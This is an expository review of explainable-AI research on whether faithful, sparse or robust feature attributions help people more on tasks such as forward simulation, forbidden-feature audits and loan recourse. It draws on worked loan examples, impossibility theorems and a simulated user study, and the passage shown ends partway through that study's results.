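# Do Faithful or Sparse Explanations Help People More on Some Decision Tasks Than on Others?

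## Explanation properties and the tasks people use explanations for

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to show people why a model produced its output. Many models used in fields such as lending and medicine are too complicated to understand by reading them, so researchers have built methods that generate explanations. They compare these explanations by properties such as how accurately they reflect the model, how short they are, and how consistent they are from one case to the next. People use explanations for different tasks, and it is an open question whether the same property is most helpful for all of them.

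A bank might use a model to recommend whether to grant loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. A compliance officer has to establish whether the model used an attribute that the law forbids, such as gender or race. A loan officer must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) argues that the applicant and the compliance officer need different explanations. The applicant may want only the few most influential factors. The compliance officer needs an accurate list of every factor, however small, because an explanation that leaves out gender when the model used it does harm. This argument is plausible, but it is a guess until it is tested with people.

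### Feature attribution

Any of the three could receive a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the model's output. For a model with *D* features, the explanation is a list of *D* numbers, $w = (w_1, \dots, w_D)$. Suppose an applicant's list has +0.6 for income, −0.9 for existing debt and 0 for gender. Taken at face value, the list means that income counted in the applicant's favour, debt counted more heavily against them, and gender had no effect.

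A list like this is a local explanation, because it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the whole model. As Nofshin and colleagues point out, learning that the model rarely uses gender does not help the loan officer determine whether it used gender for the current applicant.

### Faithfulness, sparsity and robustness

Nofshin and colleagues give a loss formula for each of three properties, so a lower value means more of the property.

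Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Putting a number on it requires some way of getting a prediction out of the explanation, since a list of attributions predicts nothing by itself. The formula multiplies each feature's value by its attribution and adds up the products, which gives $x^\top w$. The loss is the expected squared gap between the model's output *f* and this rebuilt output:

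$$\text{faithfulness loss} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x'|x)}\left[\left(f(x') - x'^\top w\right)^2\right]$$

The distribution *p* supplies points *x′* close to the applicant *x*, so the explanation has to hold for slightly different applicants too. For a model that answers only yes or no, the rebuilt answer is yes when $x^\top w$ is above zero. The loss is the share of nearby points at which the rebuilt answer differs from the model's.

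Sparsity is how few features an explanation gives a non-zero weight, and the formula simply counts them:

$$\text{sparsity loss} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}(w_d \neq 0)$$

An attribution over twenty features with seventeen zeros has a loss of 3.

Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The formula searches all inputs within a distance *r* of the applicant for the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input, where *w′* is the explanation for *x′*:

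$$\text{robustness loss} = \max_{\|x - x'\| \le r} \frac{\|w - w'\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart. One applicant's explanation gives income a weight of 0.8 and debt a weight of 0.1, and the other's swaps these weights. The explanations are about 0.99 apart, so the ratio of their distance to the applicants' distance is about 9.9. Using the other's explanation would badly mislead either applicant.

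An explanation that assigns zero to every feature for every applicant is perfectly sparse and robust but gives no information. Nofshin and colleagues therefore impose sparsity or robustness first, then make the explanation as faithful as that constraint allows. If the model is complicated, the resulting explanation may not be very faithful.

### Competing formulas for the same property

Each of these properties can be written as many other formulas. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, searched five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, followed the citations, and searched more widely for the terms they found. They report that researchers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They sort nearly all the formulas into four families: robustness, faithfulness, complexity (which includes sparsity)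 and homogeneity, meaning whether an explanation is equally good for different groups of people. Nofshin and colleagues put the survey's total at over 100 formulas, including more than 23 for robustness.

Whether an explanation counts as robust can depend on the formula used. Some researchers measure robustness by the average change in the explanation across the neighbourhood, because a few unusual points can determine the maximum. An explanation that is stable almost everywhere but changes sharply at one point scores well on the average and very poorly on the ratio above.

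Complexity has the same difficulty. It can be measured by counting features or by entropy, which is low when one feature carries nearly all the weight. Five features with equal weights have an entropy of 1.61. If one carries 96 per cent of the weight and the others carry 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.22. Counting features gives 5 in both cases. Subhash and colleagues concede that entropy may not match what people find complex. The same doubt applies to every computational metric, meaning any score for an explanation property that a researcher can calculate without asking people.

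### Why two faithfulness scores can disagree

Faithfulness is the hardest property to measure, because two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when the features named in an explanation are removed. A small fall suggests false positives, meaning that the explanation includes features that do not matter. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the named features are kept. A large fall suggests false negatives, meaning that the explanation omits features that do matter.

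Suppose a model starts every applicant at a 0.1 probability of denial. It adds 0.6 if the file shows a missed payment, a default, or both, and 0.2 for heavy credit-card use. An applicant with all three has a 0.9 probability of denial. One explanation of this prediction might name only the missed payment, and another might name only the card use.

| Explanation names | Output after removing it | Output after keeping only it | Fall on comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Fall on sufficiency (lower is better) |
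|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Card use | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Card use is the better explanation on comprehensiveness and the missed payment is the better one on sufficiency, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, a close relative of the faithfulness formula above. They trace the problem to ambiguity in the explanation itself. A reader could take "missed payment" to mean that the denial depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough for a denial. If the bank denies anyone above 0.5, the missed payment was enough, but the denial did not depend on it, because the default would have produced the same result.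 They argue that better measurement cannot settle which score to use, and that the choice has to be based on what the explanation is for.

Removing a feature also requires choosing a filler value, because the model still needs an input there. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier using Deletion, a metric that replaces the most important pixels step by step and tracks the fall in the output. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler. They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value. Methods that multiply weight by value therefore do best with the zero filler, and methods that report only the weight do best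 with noise.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites earlier findings that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and recommends reporting several of them and how they disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes grading metrics by "diagnosticity", the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This works if we already know which explanation is more faithful. For the missed payment and card use, it is hard to see how anyone could know that before deciding what the applicant or the bank wants the explanation for.

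Subhash and colleagues suggest that the properties an explanation needs may depend on how it will be used. A loan applicant who will act on the listed features needs a short list with no false positives. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can use her own knowledge to rule out false positives, worries more about missing features, and is willing to read a longer list.

### The tasks

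To study such uses, researchers turn them into tasks, each with fixed information, a question and a standard for a correct answer.

| Task | What the person sees | What the person answers | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Input and explanation | What the model's output will be | The model's actual output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Input, output, explanation and a proposed change | How the output would move | How the output does move after the change |
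| Forbidden-feature task | Input, output and explanation | Whether the model relied on the forbidden feature | Whether removing the feature changes the output |
| Advised decision | The case, the model's recommendation and (usually) an explanation | What to do about the case | The right decision given the facts of the world |
| Recourse | Their own data, the decision and an explanation | What to change | Whether a feasible change gets a different decision |

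Forward simulation is the task of predicting the model's output for a given input, and researchers often use it to test whether people understand a model. The output must stay hidden, because otherwise people could copy it and would score as well with a useless explanation as with a good one. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the applicant. In the version by Nofshin and colleagues, the person uses the feature values, the attributions and the weighted sum $x^\top w$, which real people have to compute in their heads.

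In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output would change if the input changed, so showing them the current output does not reveal the answer. Nofshin and colleagues change one feature at a time by a set amount, Δ, and ask whether the output would fall, meaning $f(x + \Delta) < f(x)$. A person can answer correctly even with a poor idea of how large the change will be.

In the forbidden-feature task, the compliance officer must judge whether the model relied on a feature it should not use, such as gender. The officer sees the output, but a denial looks the same whether or not gender contributed to it. If *d* is the forbidden feature, the correct answer is yes when $f(x) \neq f(x \text{ without } d)$. (Nofshin and colleagues print this formula with an equals sign, which reverses the answer their wording describes.) Computing the output "without *d*" again requires a filler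 value, so the answer could depend on what the researcher substitutes for gender. Even a small influence matters in this task. Suppose a model gives gender a weight of 0.01 and an explanation rounds it to zero. With gender coded as 0 or 1, the squared error is at most 0.0001, which has little effect on measured faithfulness, but the officer would wrongly conclude that the model did not use gender.

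An advised decision is a decision about the world that a person makes after seeing the model's recommendation. For the loan officer, the right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay, and the model can be wrong about that. Because the officer sees the recommendation before deciding, they can follow it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or reject it when it is right.

A loan officer with a good model can do well without any explanation by following the model, which makes the value of an explanation harder to isolate. Nofshin and colleagues kept to tasks in which people need the explanation to make an informed choice, so that differences in performance would reflect the explanation's properties. A faithful explanation describes the model, not the borrower. It may reveal that the model relied on a bad reason, but the officer still needs knowledge from elsewhere to recognise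 that the reason is bad.

Recourse means changes a person can make to get a different decision from the model. Nofshin and colleagues treat the rejected applicant's problem as counterfactual simulation, which is a similar task. But in their counterfactual task, the researcher picks the change and the participant only has to predict the direction of its effect. A real applicant has to find a change that they can make and that is large enough to turn a denial into an approval.

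An explanation can be faithful by a reasonable standard and still serve the applicant badly. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for a denial, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with B-Shap, a method that compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference applicant and divides the difference among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where a short credit history and high card use together raise the model's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more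 than correcting either of the listed factors. If the card balance was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always solve the problem. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the missed payment and the default, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would score both factors at zero.

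### What would show that the best property depends on the task

The best property depends on the task only if the ranking of explanations changes between tasks, so that people do better with a sparse explanation in one task and with a faithful one that lists every feature in another. A result from a single task is not evidence of such a change. If people do better at forward simulation with the sparse explanation, that is evidence that sparsity helps in forward simulation, but the sparse explanation might also be better for every other task. The bank could then give it to the applicant, the compliance officer and the loan officer.

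A change in the size of the advantage is a weaker result. If the sparse explanation leads by 20 percentage points in forward simulation and by 3 in the forbidden-feature task, the choice of explanation matters less for the compliance officer, but the sparse one is still better in both tasks. A difference that is statistically significant in one task but not in another is also not enough to show that the advantage depends on the task, because the nonsignificant result may come from a small sample or from questions that everyone found easy.

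The comparison also has to hold other factors fixed. Nofshin and colleagues note that one earlier study of counterfactual simulation got the best results with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, while another study of the same task found that a method called Prototype worked better. If studies of one task can disagree, then finding different best methods in separate studies of different tasks is weak evidence that the best method depends on the task. The model has to be suitable too. When its output depends on whether a single feature passes a threshold, the most faithful explanation is also the sparsest and the most robust, so no task could show which property helps people more.

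Finally, LIME and Prototype differ in many ways, so even a clean reversal between them would not show which property caused it. The most direct test would be to build explanations that differ in a chosen property, use them to explain the same model in at least two tasks, and check whether the order of people's scores reverses between tasks.

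## What theory says about matching properties to tasks

A toy model shows why the best explanation might change with the task, and how much of that change depends on the way researchers score the task.

### A model with three features

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the score

$$3a + 2b + 0.4c$$

is above zero, and the law forbids the use of *c*. A faithful explanation gives the model's own weights, (3, 2, 0.4). A sparse explanation drops the smallest weight and gives (3, 2, 0). Two applicants, Ruth and Tom, get these scores:

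| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Model's score | Score from the sparse explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.94 (approve) | 0.90 (approve) |
| Tom | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.5 | 0.10 (approve) | −0.10 (deny) |

For Ruth, the sparse explanation would be the better choice for forward simulation, because it predicts the model's output correctly and leaves one fewer product to calculate. But it misleads a compliance officer by showing *c* as having no weight, which is false. For Tom, it fails at both tasks, because it predicts a denial when the model approved him and omits the feature that got him approved.

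Whether it failed the officer in Ruth's case depends on what it means for the model to rely on *c*. One possible standard is that *c* has a non-zero weight, and by that standard the model relied on *c* for both applicants. Nofshin and colleagues instead say that the model relies on *c* if removing *c* changes the output. If we set *c* to zero, Ruth's score drops from 0.94 to 0.90 and she still gets the loan, so by their standard the model did not rely on *c* for her. Tom's score drops from 0.10 to −0.10 and he loses the loan, so the model did rely on *c* for him.

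By the output standard, the sparse explanation gives the right answer for Ruth. The faithful one could mislead an officer who takes any non-zero number as proof of reliance on gender. To answer correctly, the officer has to work out the score with and without *c*. A rule against using gender at all seems closer to the weight standard, but an applicant who asks whether they were denied the loan because of their gender is asking about the output.

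The example also shows how the choice of test cases can create or hide a difference between tasks. Suppose each feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The sparse explanation then predicts the wrong output for 1 applicant in 30. Because the sparse score is the model's score with *c* set to zero, these are also the applicants whose output changes when *c* is removed. An officer who reads the zero as "the model did not rely on *c*" is wrong about all of them and right about the other 29 in 30, so her accuracy is 97 per cent, the same as in forward simulation. If a researcher instead tests her on a set of applicants in which *c* mattered half the time, but tests forward simulation on random applicants, the scores become 50 and 97 per cent. Most of that gap comes from the sampling.

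A short explanation can still describe the model accurately. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose explaining a single decision instead of listing weights. They count the fewest features one has to reset to typical values to flip the decision. If zero is the typical value for every feature, resetting *a* alone turns Ruth's approval into a denial, so "because of *a*" is a complete explanation of her result in this sense. They report that the count is low for most common types of model, even when the model uses many features overall.

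The number of features that must change to alter the model's rating depends on the starting applicant. In the loan example, the typical applicant has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000. Raising the loan above $10,000 is enough to make that applicant a high risk. But a real applicant who rents, has only a high school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000 must change two features before the model rates them a low risk.

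This kind of explanation can also fail the compliance officer. Resetting either *c* or *a* flips Tom's approval, so a method that returns only one of them may return *a*. Sun and colleagues also offer a restricted version that leaves chosen features out of the explanation for legal or ethical reasons. Their example is age, which a rejected applicant cannot change. Leaving it out is sensible for the applicant, but an officer checking for age discrimination would then have an explanation that can never mention age.

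### Why the properties conflict

In the three-feature model, faithfulness conflicts only with sparsity. The weights are the same for every applicant, so the faithful explanation is also perfectly robust. Faithfulness and robustness can conflict when the model is nonlinear. For example, the slope of $x^2$ is 2 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$. If a faithful explanation matches the slope, it has to give different numbers at the two points. A perfectly robust explanation gives the same number at both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

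In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) consider faithfulness, robustness, low complexity and smoothness. Smoothness means that similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar numbers. They state that no explanation can maximise all four properties unless the model is linear, meaning its slope is constant. Even a linear model may not allow this, since the bank's model is linear and still forces a choice between listing *c* and leaving it out.

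Their method accepts the conflict and lets the user set the balance. Each property has a loss $L_i$, each loss gets a weight $\lambda_i$, and the method searches for the explanation *E* of the model *f* with the smallest weighted total:

$$E^* = \arg\min_E \sum_i \lambda_i \, L_i(E; f)$$

Complexity is measured as the sum of the absolute attributions, which is easier to minimise than a count of non-zero attributions and still pushes small ones to exactly zero. In the bank's model, if faithfulness, measured by the squared gap from the slope, gets a weight of 0.7 and complexity gets 0.3, the best explanation is about (2.79, 1.79, 0.19). With weights of 0.5 each, it is (2.5, 1.5, 0). The forbidden feature, *c*, drops out once complexity's weight passes about 0.44. The complexity penalty also shrinks the attributions to *a* and *b*, so removing *c* this way makes the explanation less accurate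 about them.

Older methods have settings that people treat as controls for the balance between faithfulness and robustness, but Tadesse and colleagues find them unreliable. SmoothGrad averages the model's slope over randomly shifted copies of the input, and researchers generally expect a wider spread of copies to make explanations more robust. For a sum of cubes, a wider spread made the explanations less faithful and no more robust. The slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and averaging it over random shifts adds the same constant at every point, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For an exponential function, averaging multiplies every slope by the same factor, which enlarges the differences, and in Tadesse and colleagues' tests a wider spread could make both faithfulness and robustness worse.

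They also compare two methods that handle several properties at once. AGG combines explanations produced by other methods, so the quality of those explanations limits its results. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to produce a collection of good compromises between properties, but the user cannot choose in advance which compromise to get. Only the weighted sum covered the full range of compromises for most of the functions they tried.

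These tests involved mathematical functions and an image classifier, but no people using the explanations. Tadesse and colleagues leave the weights to the user and point to experiments with people, including that of Nofshin and colleagues, for guidance on which property a task most needs. A user who knows that faithfulness should come before sparsity in an audit still does not know whether 0.3 is a good weight for complexity.

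A weight that works for one model may not work for another, either. Suppose the bank multiplies every coefficient in its model by ten, so that it approves when $30a + 20b + 4c$ is above zero. Its decisions stay the same. But weights of 0.5 each now give (29.5, 19.5, 3.5), and *c* is back in the explanation, because multiplying by ten makes squared errors a hundred times larger and the complexity penalty only ten times larger. Choosing the weights for a task therefore requires producing explanations at several settings and testing which ones people do the task best with.

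### When attributions do no better than guessing

A weighted sum of losses is useful only if the losses measure something the task requires. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two respected methods can meet the conditions used to justify them and still be useless for answering what-if questions.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. SHAP averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other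 features, while Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For Ruth, with a baseline of zero, both methods give 1.5, −0.6 and 0.04, which add up to her score of 0.94.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the model behaves when one feature changes within some range. They treat this as a choice between two candidate behaviours. The score might rise as income rises, for example, or it might fall. Call the person's success rate on rising models the specificity and their success rate on falling models the sensitivity, and take each for the worst model of its kind. The theorem is that

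$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so the two rates can never add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. No rule for reading the attributions comes with a better guarantee than ignoring them.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but receive the same attribution. In an example with one feature, the applicant is at 0 and the baseline is a single comparison point at 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output at 0 minus the output at 1. One model's output falls steadily from 0 to −1 between the two points. The other's also starts at 0, but rises to 0.2 when the feature reaches 0.2, then falls to −1. The attribution is 1 in both cases, yet a small increase in the feature lowers the applicant's score under the first model and raises it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists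 for any two local behaviours and any attribution value. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because one can build a model that depends on only one of them.

The construction bends the model outside the range the person is asking about, so the theorem assumes that the baseline includes points there. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to bend this way. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, so the theorem does not apply to Ruth and Tom.

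The theorem applies to both recourse and the search for forbidden features. Attributions do not guarantee that more income would help when income's attribution is positive, or that changing gender would leave the output unchanged when gender's is zero. People do read attributions as if they did. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took near-zero Shapley values (which SHAP calculates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

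This is a worst-case result, and a model trained on real data may be nothing like that. For one simple family of curved models, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time on average, which is poor but better than chance.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time within a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including the plain slope, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

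The result supports the view that a faithfulness formula has to fit the task, but it doesn't show that faithful explanations in general fail at what-if questions. Completeness is only one kind of accuracy. It means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, whereas a what-if question is about how the output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain slope answers a what-if question perfectly when the change is small enough. The result doesn't show whether a sparse version of an explanation would serve people better or worse than a full one.

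Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model many times to get the answer. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real cases caught, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. The question about Tom takes only two runs once the bank and the officer agree that "without *c*" means setting it to zero. An officer who can run the model hardly needs an attribution for this task, and the choice between faithful and sparse explanations matters mainly for people who cannot run it.

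### Why recourse and robustness can be incompatible

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves open the possibility that a better attribution method would solve the applicant's problem. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, rule out one such method, which would both provide recourse and be robust.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models whose output never jumps, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust, even though both requirements are weak. They treat the attributions as a direction in which to change the features. An explanation provides recourse if moving in that direction, by no more than the person can manage, improves the outcome enough. Any direction that works will do, the size of the numbers does not matter, and if no change within reach would help, the explanation can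 be anything. A method is robust if its explanation never jumps as the input changes, however steeply it varies, which is a weaker condition than the formula in the previous section.

One of their examples is an automatic check that accepts a profile photo if the person stands out from the background. Let *d* be the person's brightness minus the background's, and let the score be $d^2$. Suppose the user needs to raise the score by 1 and can change *d* by at most 2. Only raising *d* works if it is above 0.75, only lowering it works if it is below −0.75, and either works in between. An explanation that provides recourse must be positive in the first case and negative in the second. If it changes continuously with *d*, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both would work.

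Common methods fail in this way. Fokkema and colleagues tried several on a rejected photo. The gradient-based methods assigned zero to every pixel, SHAP assigned every pixel a tiny negative number, and one version of LIME assigned every pixel a large positive number. Making the whole picture lighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped.

Methods that instead find the nearest acceptable input always provide recourse, but they are less robust. Suppose the model rejects everyone inside a circle. Two people just either side of the centre get opposite advice, because the nearest points on the edge are in opposite directions.

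The theorem's conditions are mild. The person's satisfaction must depend only on the model's output before and after the change, some change in output must satisfy them where leaving it unchanged would not, and the features must have enough room to vary. But the theorem shows only that for some models, no explanation can have both properties. Both are possible for a linear model, and more generally whenever the acceptable inputs form a single region without dents or holes, because the nearest acceptable point is then unique and moves gradually as the input changes. The photo check has no such single region, because "person much lighter" and "person much darker" are separate. Fokkema and colleagues expect the two properties to conflict for most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks.

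When recourse and robustness conflict, they would give up robustness, since recourse is the reason for giving the explanation. They also suggest listing several options instead of one. A user who reads "lighten the background or darken it" is not affected by a jump from one option to the other.

In theory, the value of robustness may depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that robust explanations may suit what-if reasoning, because they capture a model's broad trend instead of small local variations. In the photo example, however, the smooth explanation doesn't help the user find a change that would work. Both points can be true because recourse requires the user to find a change, while counterfactual simulation does not. An experiment on counterfactual simulation is therefore weak evidence about recourse.

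Two recent preprints add to the list of conflicts. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) presents a theorem that no explanation can be both faithful and stable near a point where the model's output jumps, such as the threshold of a yes-or-no decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not whether attributions add up.

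### What an explanation is worth in a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision, rather than starting from properties such as faithfulness or sparsity.

A decision in their account has a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world and a utility *u* that scores each action in each state. For the loan officer, the actions are to approve or deny, and the state is whether the applicant would repay. Now imagine an ideal officer who knows how often every piece of information goes with every state. After seeing some information *V*, she picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility given what she now believes about the state *s*. Her average result is

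$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[u(a, s) \mid V = v\right]\right]$$

The value of a new piece of information is the increase in *R* when she gets it.

If she already has the inputs *X* and the model's output $\hat{Y}$, an explanation *Z* has no value to her:

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

The explanation is calculated from the model's inputs and output, so it cannot contain any information about the borrower that is not already in them. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that information derived from other information is never more useful than its source. By the same argument, the model's recommendation is of no use to an ideal officer who has all of the model's inputs. In an advised decision where she sees all of them, the most faithful explanation is no more useful to her than an empty one.

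Real officers do benefit from recommendations, so the result is best read as showing that any benefit of an explanation has to come from the person's limits. Guo and colleagues describe people who perceive the inputs imprecisely, and people who form the right beliefs but choose badly. An explanation can help the first group if using it takes less effort than working out what all the inputs imply, but nothing in this argument favours faithfulness as such.

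The result does not apply to questions about the model itself. Suppose the compliance officer does not know whether the bank uses $3a + 2b + 0.4c$ or $a + 2b + 2c$. Ruth gets her loan under both formulas, scoring 0.94 under the first and 0.10 under the second. Without *c*, she would still get it under the first but not under the second, where her score would fall to −0.10. However rational the officer is, she cannot work out from Ruth's data and the approval whether *c* made the difference. She can learn this from a faithful explanation, because it depends on which model the bank uses as well as on the inputs and output. Explanations can therefore inform even an ideal person in forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and the forbidden-feature task, if they do not already know the model.

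An ideal officer could do the forbidden-feature task even with the sparse explanation. From the weights (3, 2, 0) and Tom's data, she can calculate a score of −0.10, which implies a denial. Since Tom was approved, she can conclude that *c* made the difference. This works for every applicant, provided she knows that the weights for *a* and *b* are exact and that *c* is the only feature left out. A real officer is more likely to see the zero and not do the calculation. On this account, the sparse explanation is worse for this task because of how people read it, which only a study of people can show.

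Guo and colleagues define three quantities to connect ideal decisions to actual behaviour. The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from using the inputs perfectly instead of knowing only how common each state is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions do not capture. The behavioural value is the change in people's results when they get the explanation. The theoretic value can show in advance that a task leaves nothing to gain, but it is the same for every explanation, so it cannot show whether a faithful or a sparse one helps more.

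Guo and colleagues apply this to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), while highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Participants were poor at the task without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. Because random highlights also raised accuracy, despite carrying no information about the model's reasons, an improvement over no explanation is weak evidence that faithfulness produced it. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, so a check beforehand would have predicted the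 disappointing result.

A third demonstration varied the length of the explanation. The task was to judge whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments, using a list of one to five features of the model's internal activity. For an ideal reader, the useful information levelled off at three features. The actual reader was the language model Qwen3-14B, serving as a proxy user (a computer model standing in for a person). It gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points from three and 4 points from five. So a reader can keep benefiting from more features after the useful information has levelled off. It is unclear whether people would also keep improving, since a longer list might tire them but not a language model.

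On this view, the choice between a faithful and a sparse explanation of the bank's model depends on how often people make mistakes. In forward simulation, the sparse explanation leads to one wrong prediction in 30 but saves one multiplication. If people's error rate is more than about 3 percentage points higher with three products than with two, they will predict the model better with the sparse explanation. In the forbidden-feature task, the sparse explanation leaves out the multiplication the officer needs to do.

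## An experiment that varied both the property and the task

Nofshin and colleagues' task definitions and loss formulas come from their experiment on which property of an explanation people need for each task. They built explanations with chosen properties, simulated people using them in three tasks, and then tested some of the simulated results on real people. They presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and revised the full preprint that September.

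The simulation came first because there are too many combinations of property, task and model to test on people. Chen and colleagues had already simulated user studies to compare explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. A result about a property, by contrast, should carry over to any method whose explanations have that property.

### Three artificial models and four explanations of each

It is hard to find the most faithful explanation of an unknown model, so Nofshin and colleagues wrote three small models whose correct weights they knew.

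- The one-feature model answers yes or no. It uses its third feature to choose between the first and the second, and its answer depends on whether the chosen feature is above 0.5. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), the third feature selects the first, and 0.6 is above 0.5.
- The ten-feature model also answers yes or no. It divides the range of its first feature into four intervals and has a different list of weights for each. The answer is yes if the weighted sum is above zero. Some weights are close to 1 and many are 0.1 or 0.2, in one direction or the other.
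- The wave model outputs a number. Each feature *x* adds $5\sin(20x) + wx$, where *w* is 20, −1, −20 or 1 depending on the feature. Plotted against one feature, the output is a straight line with a ripple on it.

They then made four kinds of explanation for each model. The faithful explanation closely matches the model around the case being explained. For the two yes-or-no models, it is the model's own weights, and for the wave model, it is a straight line fitted to nearby points. The sparse explanation has only two non-zero weights. The robust explanation uses the same weights for every case. The fourth is both sparse and robust, with the same two non-zero weights for every case.

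Nofshin and colleagues adjusted some explanations so that they would differ from the others only in the chosen property. They made some sparse explanations less stable by multiplying all their weights by four in randomly chosen cases, which makes the weights vary more from case to case but doesn't change any yes-or-no answer. On the one-feature model, the most faithful explanation is already sparse, so they added weights to make it longer. This second adjustment matters a great deal for the results on sparsity.

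For the ten-feature model, the weighted sum from the faithful explanation gives the wrong answer in about 5 per cent of cases. The other three kinds of explanation are wrong in 41 to 45 per cent, not much better than tossing a coin. In the previous section's loan example, dropping the smallest weight produced a wrong prediction for 1 applicant in 30. The gap in accuracy between the faithful explanation and the others is therefore wider for the ten-feature model than a bank would often face.

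### A decision tree that stands in for a person

The proxy user is a decision tree of depth two, so it applies at most two yes-or-no tests before giving an answer. In the forbidden-feature task, a sensible first test would be whether the forbidden feature's attribution is above zero. Nofshin and colleagues trained a separate tree for each task on ten examples with correct answers, because a person would study about that many in one sitting.

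The tree receives the feature values, the attributions and the weighted sum of the two, all rounded to one significant figure. In a second version with a limited "cognitive budget", the weighted sum includes only the two largest weights, to imitate a person who has no time for more arithmetic. Nofshin and colleagues wanted a proxy good enough to rank explanations, and do not claim that people think like decision trees. When they replaced the tree with a small neural network, the rankings mostly stayed the same.

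Three tasks, three models and two proxies make 18 simulated studies, each with 500 test cases.

In the forbidden-feature task, the faithful explanation did best on the ten-feature model. It shows weights as small as 0.05, while the sparse explanation shows all but the top two as zero. The wave model always uses all its features, so the answer is always yes and no explanation has an advantage.

In counterfactual simulation, the robust explanation did best on the wave model. Nofshin and colleagues think this is because it shows the main trend, while the faithful explanation describes the ripple.

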